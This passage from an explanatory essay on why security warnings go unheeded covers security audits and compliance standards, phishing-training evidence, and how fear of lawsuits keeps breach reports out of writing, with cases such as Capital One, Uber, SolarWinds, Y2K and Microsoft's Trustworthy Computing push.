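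The wave of attacks that many people expected did not follow. Whittaker partly credits the organisations that patched early and mostly kept the secret, but also thinks everyone was lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted. A prevented disaster is hard to tell from a false alarm, but comparing servers patched on the first day with similar ones patched weeks later would show how much patching quickly helped.

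### What an auditor looks at

A company that seldom finds time for prevention may still have to pass a security audit, in which someone checks its systems and paperwork against a written standard. A common example is PCI DSS, the standard for card payments, which is written by a council that the big card companies founded. A large merchant hires and pays an approved assessor, while a smaller one can usually fill in a questionnaire about itself.

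If the booking company is large enough to need an assessor, the two first agree which systems handle card payments or connect to those that do. The old loyalty server holds names and addresses but no card numbers, so if it is cut off from the payment systems, the audit needn't cover it. The assessor would miss it anyway, because it isn't on the company's list of servers, which the assessor works from.

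The assessor then examines a sample. If five of the 200 listed servers lack an important patch and the assessor checks 20 at random, the chance of missing all five is about 59%. A larger sample would lower that chance, but no sample can include a server that is missing from the list. For some requirements, the assessor also relies on documents and on what staff say, and lawyers may already have toned down the company's internal assessments.

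An assessor who signs a compliance certificate vouches that the systems examined met the written requirements at the time of the audit. Customers may read the certificate as a much broader promise that the company is safe.

An assessor who fails too many clients may also lose them to a more relaxed competitor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues let some industrial plants go on choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. For other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had their readings checked. These independent auditors reported pollution much more honestly, and the plants they inspected then polluted less. Security auditors may behave better or worse than the auditors in Gujarat, but they often have the same reason to please the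 client.

Companies that grade their own security can overstate it without the help of a lenient auditor. In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the defence contractor MORSECORP would pay $4.6m to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. The company had reported a score of 104 to the Pentagon, on a scale from −203 to 110, but in 2022 an outside consultant told it that the true score was −142. The company took 11 months to correct the figure, and by then the government had sent it a subpoena. No independent auditor had approved the 104, so the case is evidence against self-assessment rather than against auditors.

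### When the standard is the weakness

A company can also follow every requirement honestly and still be vulnerable. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined three American standards for requirements that would cause trouble if companies followed them to the letter: PCI DSS, the IRS's rules for protecting tax records, and a standard for companies that run the electric grid.

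At least three researchers independently read each standard line by line and recorded every problem they saw. They kept only the 148 problems they all agreed on. Some requirements were too vague or left out steps that a secure system needs. Others were impossible to enforce or would directly expose data. Unclear deadlines and unclear divisions of responsibility appeared across all three standards. Unclear responsibility was also a problem in Equifax's patching.

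The researchers then showed 49 of the problems to four outside specialists in the standards, two of whom had helped to write or oversee one. The specialists confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. We can't use these results to estimate what share of all 148 problems are real, because the researchers gave priority to the most dangerous ones when choosing which to show. But the specialists worked in compliance and had more reason to defend the standards than to criticise them.

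This method finds faults in a standard without weighing them against the attacks the standard prevents. It also assumes that companies follow the text literally, though its writers often intend it as a guide. That assumption is partly justified, since all four specialists had seen auditors use such documents as line-by-line checklists.

When Stevens and colleagues tried to report the weaknesses they had found in standards, they could find no clear process for doing so. By the time they published, their work had led to one change in PCI DSS. An engineer who sees that an official requirement is dangerous may likewise not know whom to warn, and her company has little reason to depart from a rule that its auditor will check.

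Auditors certified the retailer Target under the card rules in September 2013, and attackers stole its customers' data that November. One such case is weak evidence about how well certification works in general. When 90% of large retailers are certified, about 90% of breached retailers will be too if certification makes no difference, and about 82% will be if it halves the risk. Defenders of a standard sometimes reply that a breached company can't have been fully compliant at the time. Investigators can nearly always find some lapse after a breach, so this argument would defend even a useless standard.

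Stevens and colleagues also describe organisations that tidy up their security shortly before an audit and neglect it until the next one. This is close to the capability trap, because the audit becomes one more urgent job. An engineer who spends three weeks collecting evidence for the auditor may well have less time for replacing old components. One organisation in the study had 10% of its workforce working only on compliance. *COMMAND* (2022) likewise criticises the Common Criteria, an international standard for secure products, because its paperwork can take resources from real improvements.

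### Training that almost everyone ignores

Researchers can assign security training at random, which makes it a good test of how much a routine requirement achieves. Companies buy it partly to change behaviour and partly to satisfy regulators and insurers. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of the hospital system at the University of California, San Diego, for eight months.

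The hospitals sent staff ten different fake phishing emails, imitating those attackers use to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Employees who clicked saw one of five pages. The control group got an ordinary error message, and the other four groups each got a different kind of advice on spotting phishing.

Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 14%, so the effect is probably real, but it is very small compared with the difference between emails. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a fake request to reset a password and 31% on a supposed change to the holiday policy.

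An attacker often needs only one person to click. If 20 employees receive an email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 88%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces that to about 82%.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of all sessions. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed more of the lessons without exercises were more likely to click, though they too may have differed from other employees before the training.

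The hospitals also required everyone to take a general security course once a year. Employees who had taken it in the past month were no less likely to fall for a fake email than those whose training was more than a year out of date. The training dates weren't randomly assigned. They depended mostly on when people had joined, which is unlikely to have had much to do with how easily they fell for a fake email.

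Other evidence is mixed. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea in which those that spent more time on training had fewer security incidents. Organisations that take training seriously probably take patching seriously too, so the training may not be the cause. In a randomised study at another large organisation, people who received training during phishing exercises did worse than those who received none.

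Annual training comes close to compliance theatre, meeting a standard's formal requirements without a matching fall in risk. A company can show its auditor that every employee finished the course, but the hospital data suggest that this record would be almost useless for predicting who will click on a phishing link. The company may still sincerely believe in the training, since most people would expect a phishing course to help and earlier laboratory studies mostly found that it did.

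### What standards are good for

Standards can change a company's decision when nothing else does. The booking company would lose $0.68m a year by paying for its full repair programme, so it refuses. If a standard required the programme and the expected penalty for going without it were $0.7m a year, the company would agree. In practice, one American energy company had to pay a $10m fine for failing to comply. Power companies complain about the grid rules but widely accept them as a necessary minimum.

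If the auditor checks only that the company has a written patching policy, the company can avoid the same penalty by paying a consultant $20,000 to write one. The company has an incentive to buy the cheapest thing that passes, so a standard improves security only to the extent that its tests are hard to pass without doing the security work.

In the 2009 essay *The Anatomy of Security Disasters*, Ranum, a veteran security specialist, credits the card rules with helping to get security into many large companies' plans, but wonders whether executives were instead reacting to a run of huge breaches at the time. If so, companies were still waiting for a failure before they acted. Ranum also describes a client that required a formal security sign-off for every new design. In Ranum's view, this mostly added delay and gave bad ideas official approval, because managers had already committed to those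 ideas.

There is some evidence that certified companies have fewer breaches. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic protections, including prompt patching. The government says that organisations with those protections make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Careful companies are more likely to apply for a certificate, so the scheme can't be responsible for the whole gap. But that could explain all of it only if applicants were already about twelve times safer than everyone else, which is hard to believe. The scheme also concentrates on a short list of practical measures, so its success doesn't tell us much about standards that run to hundreds of pages.

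A standard may help the engineer most by setting a deadline. Her manager can more easily put off fixing a server that attackers might find some day than one that will make the company fail its audit in May. She can also quote a rule instead of asking him to trust her estimate of the danger. But this works only for flaws that the auditor will check, and the audit doesn't cover the loyalty server. If she learns that warnings get attention only when they mention the audit, she may stop giving the others.

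## How fear of lawsuits keeps warnings out of writing

Suppose the engineer sends her manager a blunt email about the loyalty server, he does nothing, and attackers later steal the 400,000 customer records. If customers sue in the United States, their lawyers can demand the company's internal documents through a process called discovery. The email would show when the company learned of the flaw and what fixing it would have involved. That would greatly strengthen the customers' claim that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care.

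The email is this damaging only because nobody acted on it. A company could avoid the problem by fixing everything its staff report, but few have the capacity, and keeping warnings out of writing is much easier. The same fear discourages written risk acceptances, because a manager's signature on one is evidence that the company knew about the risk and chose not to fix it. A dated email may protect the engineer from blame, but her company's lawyers would probably prefer that she give the warning by phone.

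### What a lawyer can keep out of court

US companies rely on two main confidentiality protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to give or obtain legal advice, including communications with a consultant who helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product immunity covers documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither makes the underlying facts secret, so the booking company couldn't hide a missing patch by telling its lawyer about it.

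After a breach, a company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. The lawyer directing the company's response often does the hiring, so that the investigators' work counts as help with legal advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that courts then ask whether the work had a legal or a business purpose. Judges consider who hired, paid and supervised the investigators, what they wrote and who received it. Preparing for a lawsuit is a legal purpose, but working out how to prevent the next attack is a business one, so some courts have treated advice on repairs as a reason to deny a report protection from disclosure.

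In 2019 the American bank Capital One discovered that someone had stolen personal data on 100 million of its customers. The next day it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. In its report, Mandiant explained which defences had failed and what the bank should do about them. Debevoise received the report first and shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and some technical staff.

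Customers sued Capital One over a data breach, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them Mandiant's report on it. The bank had failed to show that the report would have been substantially different if nobody had expected a lawsuit. It had also signed a contract with Mandiant before the breach and had at first paid for the work from a business budget.

Other companies had lost similar arguments before 2020, and some have won since. In 2021, a court let the hotel group Marriott keep investigators' documents confidential. The Capital One ruling probably weakened lawyers' confidence more than it changed the law, because a prominent law firm had followed standard practice and still lost. One breach attorney told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases produced a written report before the ruling, and at most 25% did afterward.

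### Investigations that end without a report

*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) and the companion law article by Schwarcz and colleagues both draw on interviews with 69 people between 2020 and 2022: 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. The second round included 23 breach attorneys and focused on the advice they gave.

None of the 23 always encouraged investigators to write a final report. About half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups".

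Lawyers were more willing to ask for a report when the company had been well defended. Several said they were unlikely to request one when an investigation found very poor security or when a lawsuit seemed likely. The companies that most need a written list of repairs may therefore be the least likely to get one, and anyone who studies the reports that were written will overestimate how secure companies are.

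The lawyers cited court rulings as their reason for the decline in written reports, and some said they changed their practice after Capital One. Lower fees may also have contributed. Insurers often pay for the investigation, and Woods and colleagues found that they typically negotiated fees about 30% below the market rate, which gives investigators less reason to spend several days writing a report.

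When investigators do write a report, lawyers often shape it. Some edit it line by line with the investigator on a video call, and one asks for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Other lawyers write their own summary for the client, which they think a court is more likely to protect.

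Many lawyers also want recommendations left out, because almost any honest list creates a legal risk for the client. One gave the example of a report that lists nine improvements when the client makes only three. If attackers later get in through a weakness that one of the other six would have removed, the report becomes evidence against the client.

Lawyers typically limit strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers. Technical employees may join a call to answer a question and then have to leave, so the people who know the systems best don't hear what went wrong. An investigator pointed out that IT directors can use a report to argue for a bigger budget, but not if it goes only to the lawyers. In one case, the investigator made an improvement the company's IT team wanted the report's top recommendation. Such a report can help staff make their case, but its priorities may partly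 reflect what they already wanted.

Investigators have little power to object. Many companies with cyber insurance call a hotline after a breach, and a law firm usually answers it and recommends the investigators. Four law firms hold 38% of the law-firm places on insurers' approved lists, according to Woods and colleagues, and the largest appears on the lists of 80% of the insurers they studied. An investigator who annoys one of these firms could lose a lot of future work. One investigator said his company called the lawyer "our client" and the breached company the "client's client".

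### What insurers hear

Insurers could use thousands of breaches to learn which protections work, and charge careful companies less. But they mostly rely on what lawyers tell them by phone. One of the largest American cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. An insurance broker said lawyers sometimes showed insurers slides but wouldn't let them keep copies or take photographs.

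The lawyers fear that sharing a document with an insurer could end its confidentiality. Many insurers accept this concern because they may have to pay for the lawsuit as well as the investigation. Some would also find a technical report hard to use. But one underwriter, who decided which companies to insure and at what price, had redesigned the insurer's approach to ransomware from personal understanding "and not from real data".

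Insurers could demand more information about breaches. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that obtained the report on a breach by refusing to pay the claim without it. Others worried that customers would move to a less demanding insurer. If so, each insurer benefits from better information about breaches but would prefer that a competitor demand it.

### Is the caution worth its price?

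Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few of those lawsuits reach discovery. Whether a company should avoid written reports therefore depends on the chance that it will have to hand one over.

Suppose that after a breach the booking company faces a 3% chance of a lawsuit that reaches discovery, and that a frank report would then add $1m to the cost of settling. The report's expected legal cost is

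$$0.03 \times \$1\text{m} = \$30{,}000.$$

If the report helps staff lower the chance of another breach by one percentage point, it saves the company 0.01 × $4m = $40,000. Including the $16m that a breach costs outsiders, the total saving is $200,000. The report is worth writing for the company alone if it costs less than $10,000 to produce.

At a larger company with a 10% chance of discovery, the legal cost rises to $100,000. If the savings stayed the same, the company would be better off without the report, although there would still be a net gain across everyone affected. These figures are invented, but the same advice could be sensible for one client and wasteful for another.

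A breach attorney has a personal reason to give cautious advice about written reports. The client will remember who asked for a report if the other side uses it in court, but is unlikely to blame the lawyer if attackers return a year later through a weakness that nobody wrote down. Schwarcz and colleagues also suspect that some firms emphasise confidentiality because it keeps lawyers in charge of breach response. That is possible, but the interviews can't separate this motive from a sincere fear of losing a lawsuit.

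### Warnings written before a breach

The evidence is weaker about documents written before a breach, which matter more to the engineer with the forgotten server. They include risk assessments and reports on penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems.

Courts rarely keep security warnings and audits confidential if they were written before a breach. These documents don't usually count as preparation for a lawsuit, because nothing has gone wrong yet and testing security is an ordinary part of running a company. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold two technology audits from the years before its 2015 breach. A court refused to allow it, even though Premera's lawyers had supervised the audits. By the same reasoning, an engineer wouldn't make an email warning confidential just by copying in a company lawyer.

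Most of the breach attorneys nevertheless tried to protect assessments, usually by hiring the security firm themselves and stating that its work would help them give legal advice. Several doubted that this would succeed in court. Few discouraged companies from doing assessments, and most thought the security benefit outweighed the legal risk. Woods and colleagues concluded that, except in rare cases, the lawyers mostly made superficial changes to contracts and reports.

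The rare cases are worrying, though. One lawyer received terrible test results and told the testers to leave their report as a draft. Another said lawyers toned down assessments and never passed particularly negative ones to the client. A third removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". Deadlines and strong language can persuade a manager to act, although some testers exaggerate the danger in the hope of selling the repair.

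The study also left out the people best placed to say whether fear of lawsuits silences engineers. The researchers interviewed outside lawyers, investigators and insurers, but not companies' own general counsel or staff at breached companies. An outside lawyer would know about a written assessment she edited, but not about an engineer who mentioned a server over lunch because his company had told him to be careful with email.

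### The case for telling people orally

Many of the lawyers replied that clients can get the same advice in a meeting. Most of those interviewed didn't think companies were less likely to follow oral recommendations, though a sizeable minority disagreed. Some lawyers said written recommendations were often standard lists copied from one client to the next, which might include improvements the company had already made or services the investigators wanted to sell.

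Early written conclusions can also be wrong. In one investigation, a chief executive learned that attackers had got into the IT director's computer and assumed the attack had started there. The computer's records later showed that it had begun earlier. An email announcing the first theory could have misled a court as well as the company. Investigators also sometimes go beyond the technical evidence. One wrote that a client had "a pervasive culture of non-compliance".

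Both objections are better reasons to edit a report carefully than to have no report. A lawyer can remove a sales pitch or an unproven theory and leave in the instruction to patch a server. Oral advice also works badly for long technical lists. One investigator asked how anyone could read out 7,000 internet addresses that a company needed to block or allow, and added that the person who heard the advice might soon leave.

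Details also get lost as findings pass from person to person. If an investigator tells a lawyer, who tells the CISO, who tells the repair team, and each passes on 90% of what they know, the team receives only about 73%. Investigators complained that lawyers misreported their recommendations, and compared the process to a game of telephone. The investigators had an interest in saying so, since they sell the written reports that lawyers tell them not to produce.

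Woods and colleagues reported participants' views on whether lawyers' advice harmed security, but weren't confident that participants could isolate its effect. Participants also had an interest in not blaming their own profession. The researchers didn't record how many people declined an interview, and their sampling method can't show how common each practice is. But they reached employees at 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that worked with more than two insurers, so the practices probably aren't confined to a few unusual firms.

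Companies were bad at learning from breaches before lawyers became central to the response. Official American guidance from 2012 described learning and improving as one of the steps companies most often left out. Lawyers may have made an existing weakness worse, but the interviews can't show by how much.

Lawyers request reports more often for well-defended companies, which would probably have fewer later breaches even if nobody read the reports. Comparing companies that received a report with those that didn't would therefore be misleading. It would be fairer to compare clients of different law firms after similar breaches, because some firms almost never request a report and others decide case by case.

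### Uber's security chief

A lawsuit against a company costs its owners money, but the authorities can also take legal action against the person responsible for security. The best-known case is that of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer.

In 2016 hackers stole the personal details of 57 million Uber customers and information on 600,000 drivers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was already investigating Uber's data security after an earlier breach. Uber paid the new hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward people who report flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber waited about a year to tell the FTC about the theft.

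A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing justice and of misprision of a felony (concealing a serious crime he knew about). A judge gave him three years' probation in 2023. A federal appeals court affirmed both convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025) and later declined to rehear the case.

Sullivan appealed over the judge's instructions to the jury. Bloomberg Law's *Uber’s Ex-Security Officer Can’t Shake Obstruction Conviction* (2025) summarises two of his arguments. He said the judge should have required the jury to find a link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC's proceedings. He also said that if the obstruction consisted of withholding information, prosecutors had to prove he had a duty to disclose it. The appeals court rejected both arguments.

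The second argument matters to other security chiefs, who may not know when staying silent becomes a crime. In his request for a rehearing, Sullivan said that the government had never before prosecuted an individual for how a company handled a cybersecurity incident, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction* (2025). The Supreme Court's official record of his last appeal, *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), shows that he asked the justices in March 2026 to hear the case. The government opposed this, and the court scheduled the request for discussion on 25 June.

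Sullivan's conviction gives security chiefs little reason to fear an engineer's warning about an unpatched server. The jury convicted him of concealing a breach from an investigation already under way, not of having weak security or writing about it. The right lesson is to tell the authorities more, but a security chief who has heard only that another was convicted over a breach might decide that it is safer to know less.

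### SolarWinds and the engineer's presentation

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates publicly traded companies, sued SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of misleading investors about the company's security before and after the attack that came to light in 2020. Tannenbaum and Rudawski describe the suit in *SolarWinds Dismissed* as the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual CISO.

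In 2018, a SolarWinds engineer shared a presentation with colleagues, including Brown, warning that the company's remote access setup was "not very secure". In 2023, the SEC quoted this warning to help argue that Brown had known about weaknesses while the company was publicly describing its security favourably. A CISO at another company could reasonably have concluded that it was dangerous to receive a frank presentation.

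In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. He found that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts contained only vague promotional claims that nobody could sue over. He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak computer security broke the rules on accounting controls, which are meant to keep a company's financial transactions accurate. He thought the SEC relied too much on hindsight in its complaint about what SolarWinds said just after discovering the attack, because the company was still investigating.

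The judge let one part of the case continue. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website, and the SEC had given enough detail to support its claim that the company's actual password and access practices differed sharply from the statement. The judge decided only that the claim could proceed, not that it was true. In 2025 the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had carried out several of the practices in the statement, including rules for complex passwords.

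The two sides announced a provisional settlement in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the decision was discretionary and did "not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case". The dismissal therefore ended the legal threat to Brown but gave other CISOs no assurance that they would be treated the same way.

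### Candour or silence?

The part of the SolarWinds case that survived in 2024 depended on a gap between the company's security practices and its public statements about them. Another company can close such a gap by improving its security or making more modest claims. It can also make the gap harder to prove by discouraging engineers from describing weaknesses in presentations. A CISO may find this easiest because it doesn't require money for repairs or the marketing department's approval.

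Tannenbaum and Rudawski, two partners at a law firm, write that the dismissal may relieve companies and CISOs who had feared a "chilling effect" on efforts to find vulnerabilities. Their opinion is evidence that the fear existed, but not that anyone found or reported fewer flaws. Splunk's survey of CISOs' worries about liability has the same limitation.

The response to the Capital One ruling is somewhat better evidence, because lawyers and investigators described changes in what they did. It shows that a single ruling can reduce how much people write down. But those lawyers were protecting a client after a breach. A CISO who fears a personal lawsuit may also want a written record that they asked for money and the chief executive refused. Fear of lawsuits could therefore lead engineers to write fewer frank documents and CISOs to write more.

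Researchers could use ticket systems to measure which effect is larger. The SEC's lawsuit mainly threatened publicly traded companies, so researchers could compare internal warnings at those companies with warnings at private ones, before and after October 2023. If blunt written warnings fell by 20% at publicly traded companies and by 5% at private ones, the case might explain up to 15 percentage points of the fall. The result would still be hard to interpret, because the SEC began to enforce new rules on disclosing serious incidents that December. Those rules could have made publicly traded companies more careful about either security or what they wrote.

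### Protecting the report but not the facts

Schwarcz and colleagues propose separating the investigation of a breach from the collection of evidence for a lawsuit. A new legal privilege would protect documents that a company produces while responding to a breach, including messages among its technical staff, whether or not a lawyer took part. The company could share these documents with insurers, regulators or business partners without losing the protection. Companies could then choose investigators for their skill and let them write down what needs repairing.

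They also suggest a rule to stop customers from using a company's later security improvements as evidence that its earlier precautions were inadequate. US courts already have a similar rule for physical safety. If a shop repairs a broken step after someone falls, the injured person generally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent. Without such a rule, a company might hesitate to add a protection after a breach because this could look like an admission of fault.

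In return, companies would have to disclose specified facts. One version would extend an existing reporting law for critical infrastructure, such as energy and telecommunications, to all severe incidents. Companies would report which vulnerabilities the attackers used and which defences were in place. A more ambitious version would require companies to preserve server logs and copies of affected disks, which customers' lawyers could obtain. The payment card industry already has a similar requirement. After some breaches, a certified investigator must examine what happened and share the findings with the industry.

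The main objection to a new privilege is that victims would lose evidence. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that consumers and shareholders would find it harder to win damages. A log can show that attackers entered through the loyalty server, but an expert has to explain why an ordinary precaution would have stopped them. Customers would have to pay for that expert themselves, while the company kept its own expert's answer confidential. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest software that turns raw evidence into readable reports, but this would help only with the more routine questions.

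Weaker lawsuits could also reduce the incentive to prevent breaches. Suppose a breach would cost the booking company $4m, including $1m from lawsuits, and the privilege halves the lawsuit costs. The company's expected yearly saving from its repair programme would drop from $320,000 to 0.08 × $3.5m = $280,000. It would refuse the programme either way, but a company for which repairs were barely worthwhile might cancel them.

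If few reports exist, victims would lose less than the objection implies. If investigators write reports after only five of every 100 breaches, and courts would release half of those, victims would lose two or three reports under the privilege. In exchange, they could get basic facts about all 100 breaches. But this depends on legislators passing both the privilege and the disclosure. Companies have a strong reason to support the first and oppose the second, and if only the privilege passed, victims would be worse off than they are now.

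Earlier proposals would also have protected security work done before a breach. Schwarcz and colleagues reject this because they found little evidence that fear of disclosure seriously impairs such work, and because customers and regulators need to see what a company knew. Under their version, the customers' lawyers could still obtain the engineer's email about the loyalty server, which is their best evidence that her manager knew about the flaw. The company would therefore still have a reason to prefer that she phone him.

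## When warnings were acted on, and what organisations did differently

In October 1998 the US Congress gave legal protection to companies that wrote frankly about the year-2000 (Y2K) software flaw, because fear of lawsuits was keeping them quiet. American companies and government agencies spent about $100bn on the flaw, which makes it the largest known case of software warnings that people acted on.

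To save memory, early programmers stored only the last two digits of a year, so 1968 became 68. This caused trouble when a calculation crossed the end of the century. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a Senate special committee gives the example of the seven years from July 1998 to July 2005. A program that reads 05 as 1905 can put the dates 93 years apart and get the interest on a loan badly wrong. Programmers had expected companies to replace their programs long before 2000, but companies kept adding to the old ones.

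### From derision to a budget

The American programmer Bob Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979. According to Time's *The History And The Hype*, he met only derision and retired in 1982.

Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, describes a similar failure at a bank where he worked. In 1986 his boss, the computer security manager, noticed that the bank's new accounting software used two-digit years. It would fail from 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. The bank would not finish installing the software until 1990, and would have to start removing it within four years of that. Senior managers replied that the board had approved the plan and that they would tolerate no opposition. Anderson's boss resigned a few months later, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on repairs. Anderson gives only his boss's side, but fixing the software in 1986 would surely have been cheaper.

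Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, cites a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations. It found that 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the Y2K problem, compared with only 15% of senior managers, who controlled the money.

The date was one thing that changed this. Managers had put off the repair because it was hard to justify to shareholders and nobody wanted to be associated with a failed attempt. By 1998 they had less than two years left, and few could count on changing jobs before the deadline. In the booking company engineer's private calculation, her expected loss from silence was 1.5 units because she had only a one in twenty chance of being blamed. If everyone knows the date of a failure and who owns the system, that chance might be 0.9. Her expected loss from silence would then be 0.3 × 0.9 × 100 = 27 units, compared with 4.6 for a warning.

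Auditors and regulators also began asking questions that executives had to answer. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that they could not approve the accounts without proof that the clients' critical systems would keep working. The SEC's *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences* (1998) reports that only 10% of annual reports filed in early 1997 mentioned "Year 2000". After the agency's staff issued guidance and then made it more specific, 70% did. The SEC still found many of the disclosures too vague, so it told companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. The SEC's chairman wrote to executives at more than 9,000 companies.

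The 10% figure would have risen anyway as the date approached. But an executive who must describe the company's readiness has to ask the technical staff about it, and engineers find it much easier to answer a question than to volunteer bad news.

### A law for frank statements

Companies had told the Senate committee that they were withholding information useful for others' repairs because they feared lawsuits if it proved inaccurate. Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). If a company labelled a written statement a "year 2000 readiness disclosure", private parties suing the company generally couldn't use the statement to prove that its contents were true. Anyone suing over a false statement had to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the statement was material and that the company had known it was false, meant to mislead or been reckless.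 The Act also suspended competition law for companies that worked together on repairs. These protections covered statements and agreements made before mid-July 2001.

Customers could still sue over the failure itself, and regulators could still bring cases. The Act protected only labelled, company-approved disclosures from use as evidence, so it would probably not have covered an engineer's blunt email to her manager. The Act made it safer for companies to warn each other but did much less for warnings inside a company.

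It is hard to tell how much the Act increased disclosure. In December 1999 Anderson was still receiving letters from suppliers that seemed "crafted by lawyers to give no bankable assurance at all". He was writing from Britain, though, where an American law offered suppliers little protection.

### Success or false alarm?

Estimates of worldwide spending range from $300bn to $500bn, though the evidence for them is poor. When the date came, hundreds of systems failed, but staff quickly corrected most of the problems and none caused serious disruption.

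*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger in advance, points out that small businesses and countries that prepared little also had few problems. He would have repaired the most critical systems and waited for the others to fail before fixing them. Anderson's survey of Cambridge University supports this, because it found no bug that would have caused serious disruption if ignored until January. If an electronic door system failed, for example, staff could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

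Thomas, who had led international Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, lists failures that testing revealed. A Swedish nuclear reactor's computers shut it down when staff set the clocks forward, and the security system at a Chrysler car plant wouldn't let anyone in or out. Other faults were missed, including one in software used by nine British hospitals. It miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

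Thomas also quotes figures that weaken Quiggin's comparison between countries. Italy, supposedly one of the least prepared countries, spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, about half the American figure of $195. Late starters could also use tools and patches that others had already paid for. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes the same point about patches. Quiggin replies that Australia should then have copied Italy. That might have been sensible for Australia, but somebody had to develop the patches first.

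The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and 4% of those, or roughly three, had a fault. Kraft considered all the controllers critical because a faulty one could mean undercooked food. The results could be used to argue either that the testing was justified or that it was excessive.

In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate committee judged the spending necessary, based on what it had learned in 1998 and early 1999. But it reported that the expected failure rate for chips built into equipment fell from 2–3% to 0.001% in late 1999, which removed much of the reason for checking every device. According to Computerworld's *Congress* (2000), a House panel also defended the federal spending by pointing out that private companies had spent heavily too. Their spending is weak evidence that the work was needed if they were mainly afraid of blame.

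Quiggin thinks organisations spent too much on Y2K repairs. Someone who proposed waiting for failures would get little credit for the savings and a lot of blame if anything broke, while nobody was punished for spending too much. These incentives were the reverse of the ones that usually discourage security repairs. Repairing banks' central systems was probably worth the cost, and checking every office device probably wasn't, but no thorough evaluation shows how much money went on each.

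### Microsoft stops work on Windows

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features when they had to choose. Microsoft had a bad reputation at the time. Just months after it released Windows XP, a serious flaw had turned up in a feature that connects devices automatically.

A book helped prompt the memo. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 Years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls that at the end of a meeting he gave Gates a copy of *Writing Secure Code*, which Howard had co-written. Gates read it over the weekend. Most engineers can't hand their warning to the chairman, and the book didn't accuse a particular manager.

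In *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, Cherry (2002) counted Trustworthy Computing as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but thought it more likely to succeed because it came from the top of the company. Microsoft then stopped work on Windows Server 2003 to retrain its developers and search the code for flaws. A conference slide citing *The New York Times* puts the number of programmers involved at 7,000, while TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) puts it at nearly 10,000. Because the company had moved the feature deadlines, managers no longer had to choose between meeting them and working on security.

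Steve Lipner and Howard, who helped run the effort, counted 62 serious security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor, Windows Server 2003, over comparable periods after release in a 2005 paper. *Inside the Windows Security Push* (Lipner and Howard, 2023) describes how the halt grew into a permanent set of security checks during development.

A fall of 61% is encouraging, but bulletins count only flaws that somebody found and Microsoft announced. If two systems each have 100 flaws, and outsiders find 60 in the first but only 25 in the second, the count falls although the code is no safer. One bulletin can also cover several flaws. Microsoft had switched off more features by default in the new system, which protects customers even if the code behind those features is no better. We therefore can't tell from the count how much of the fall was due to the halt.

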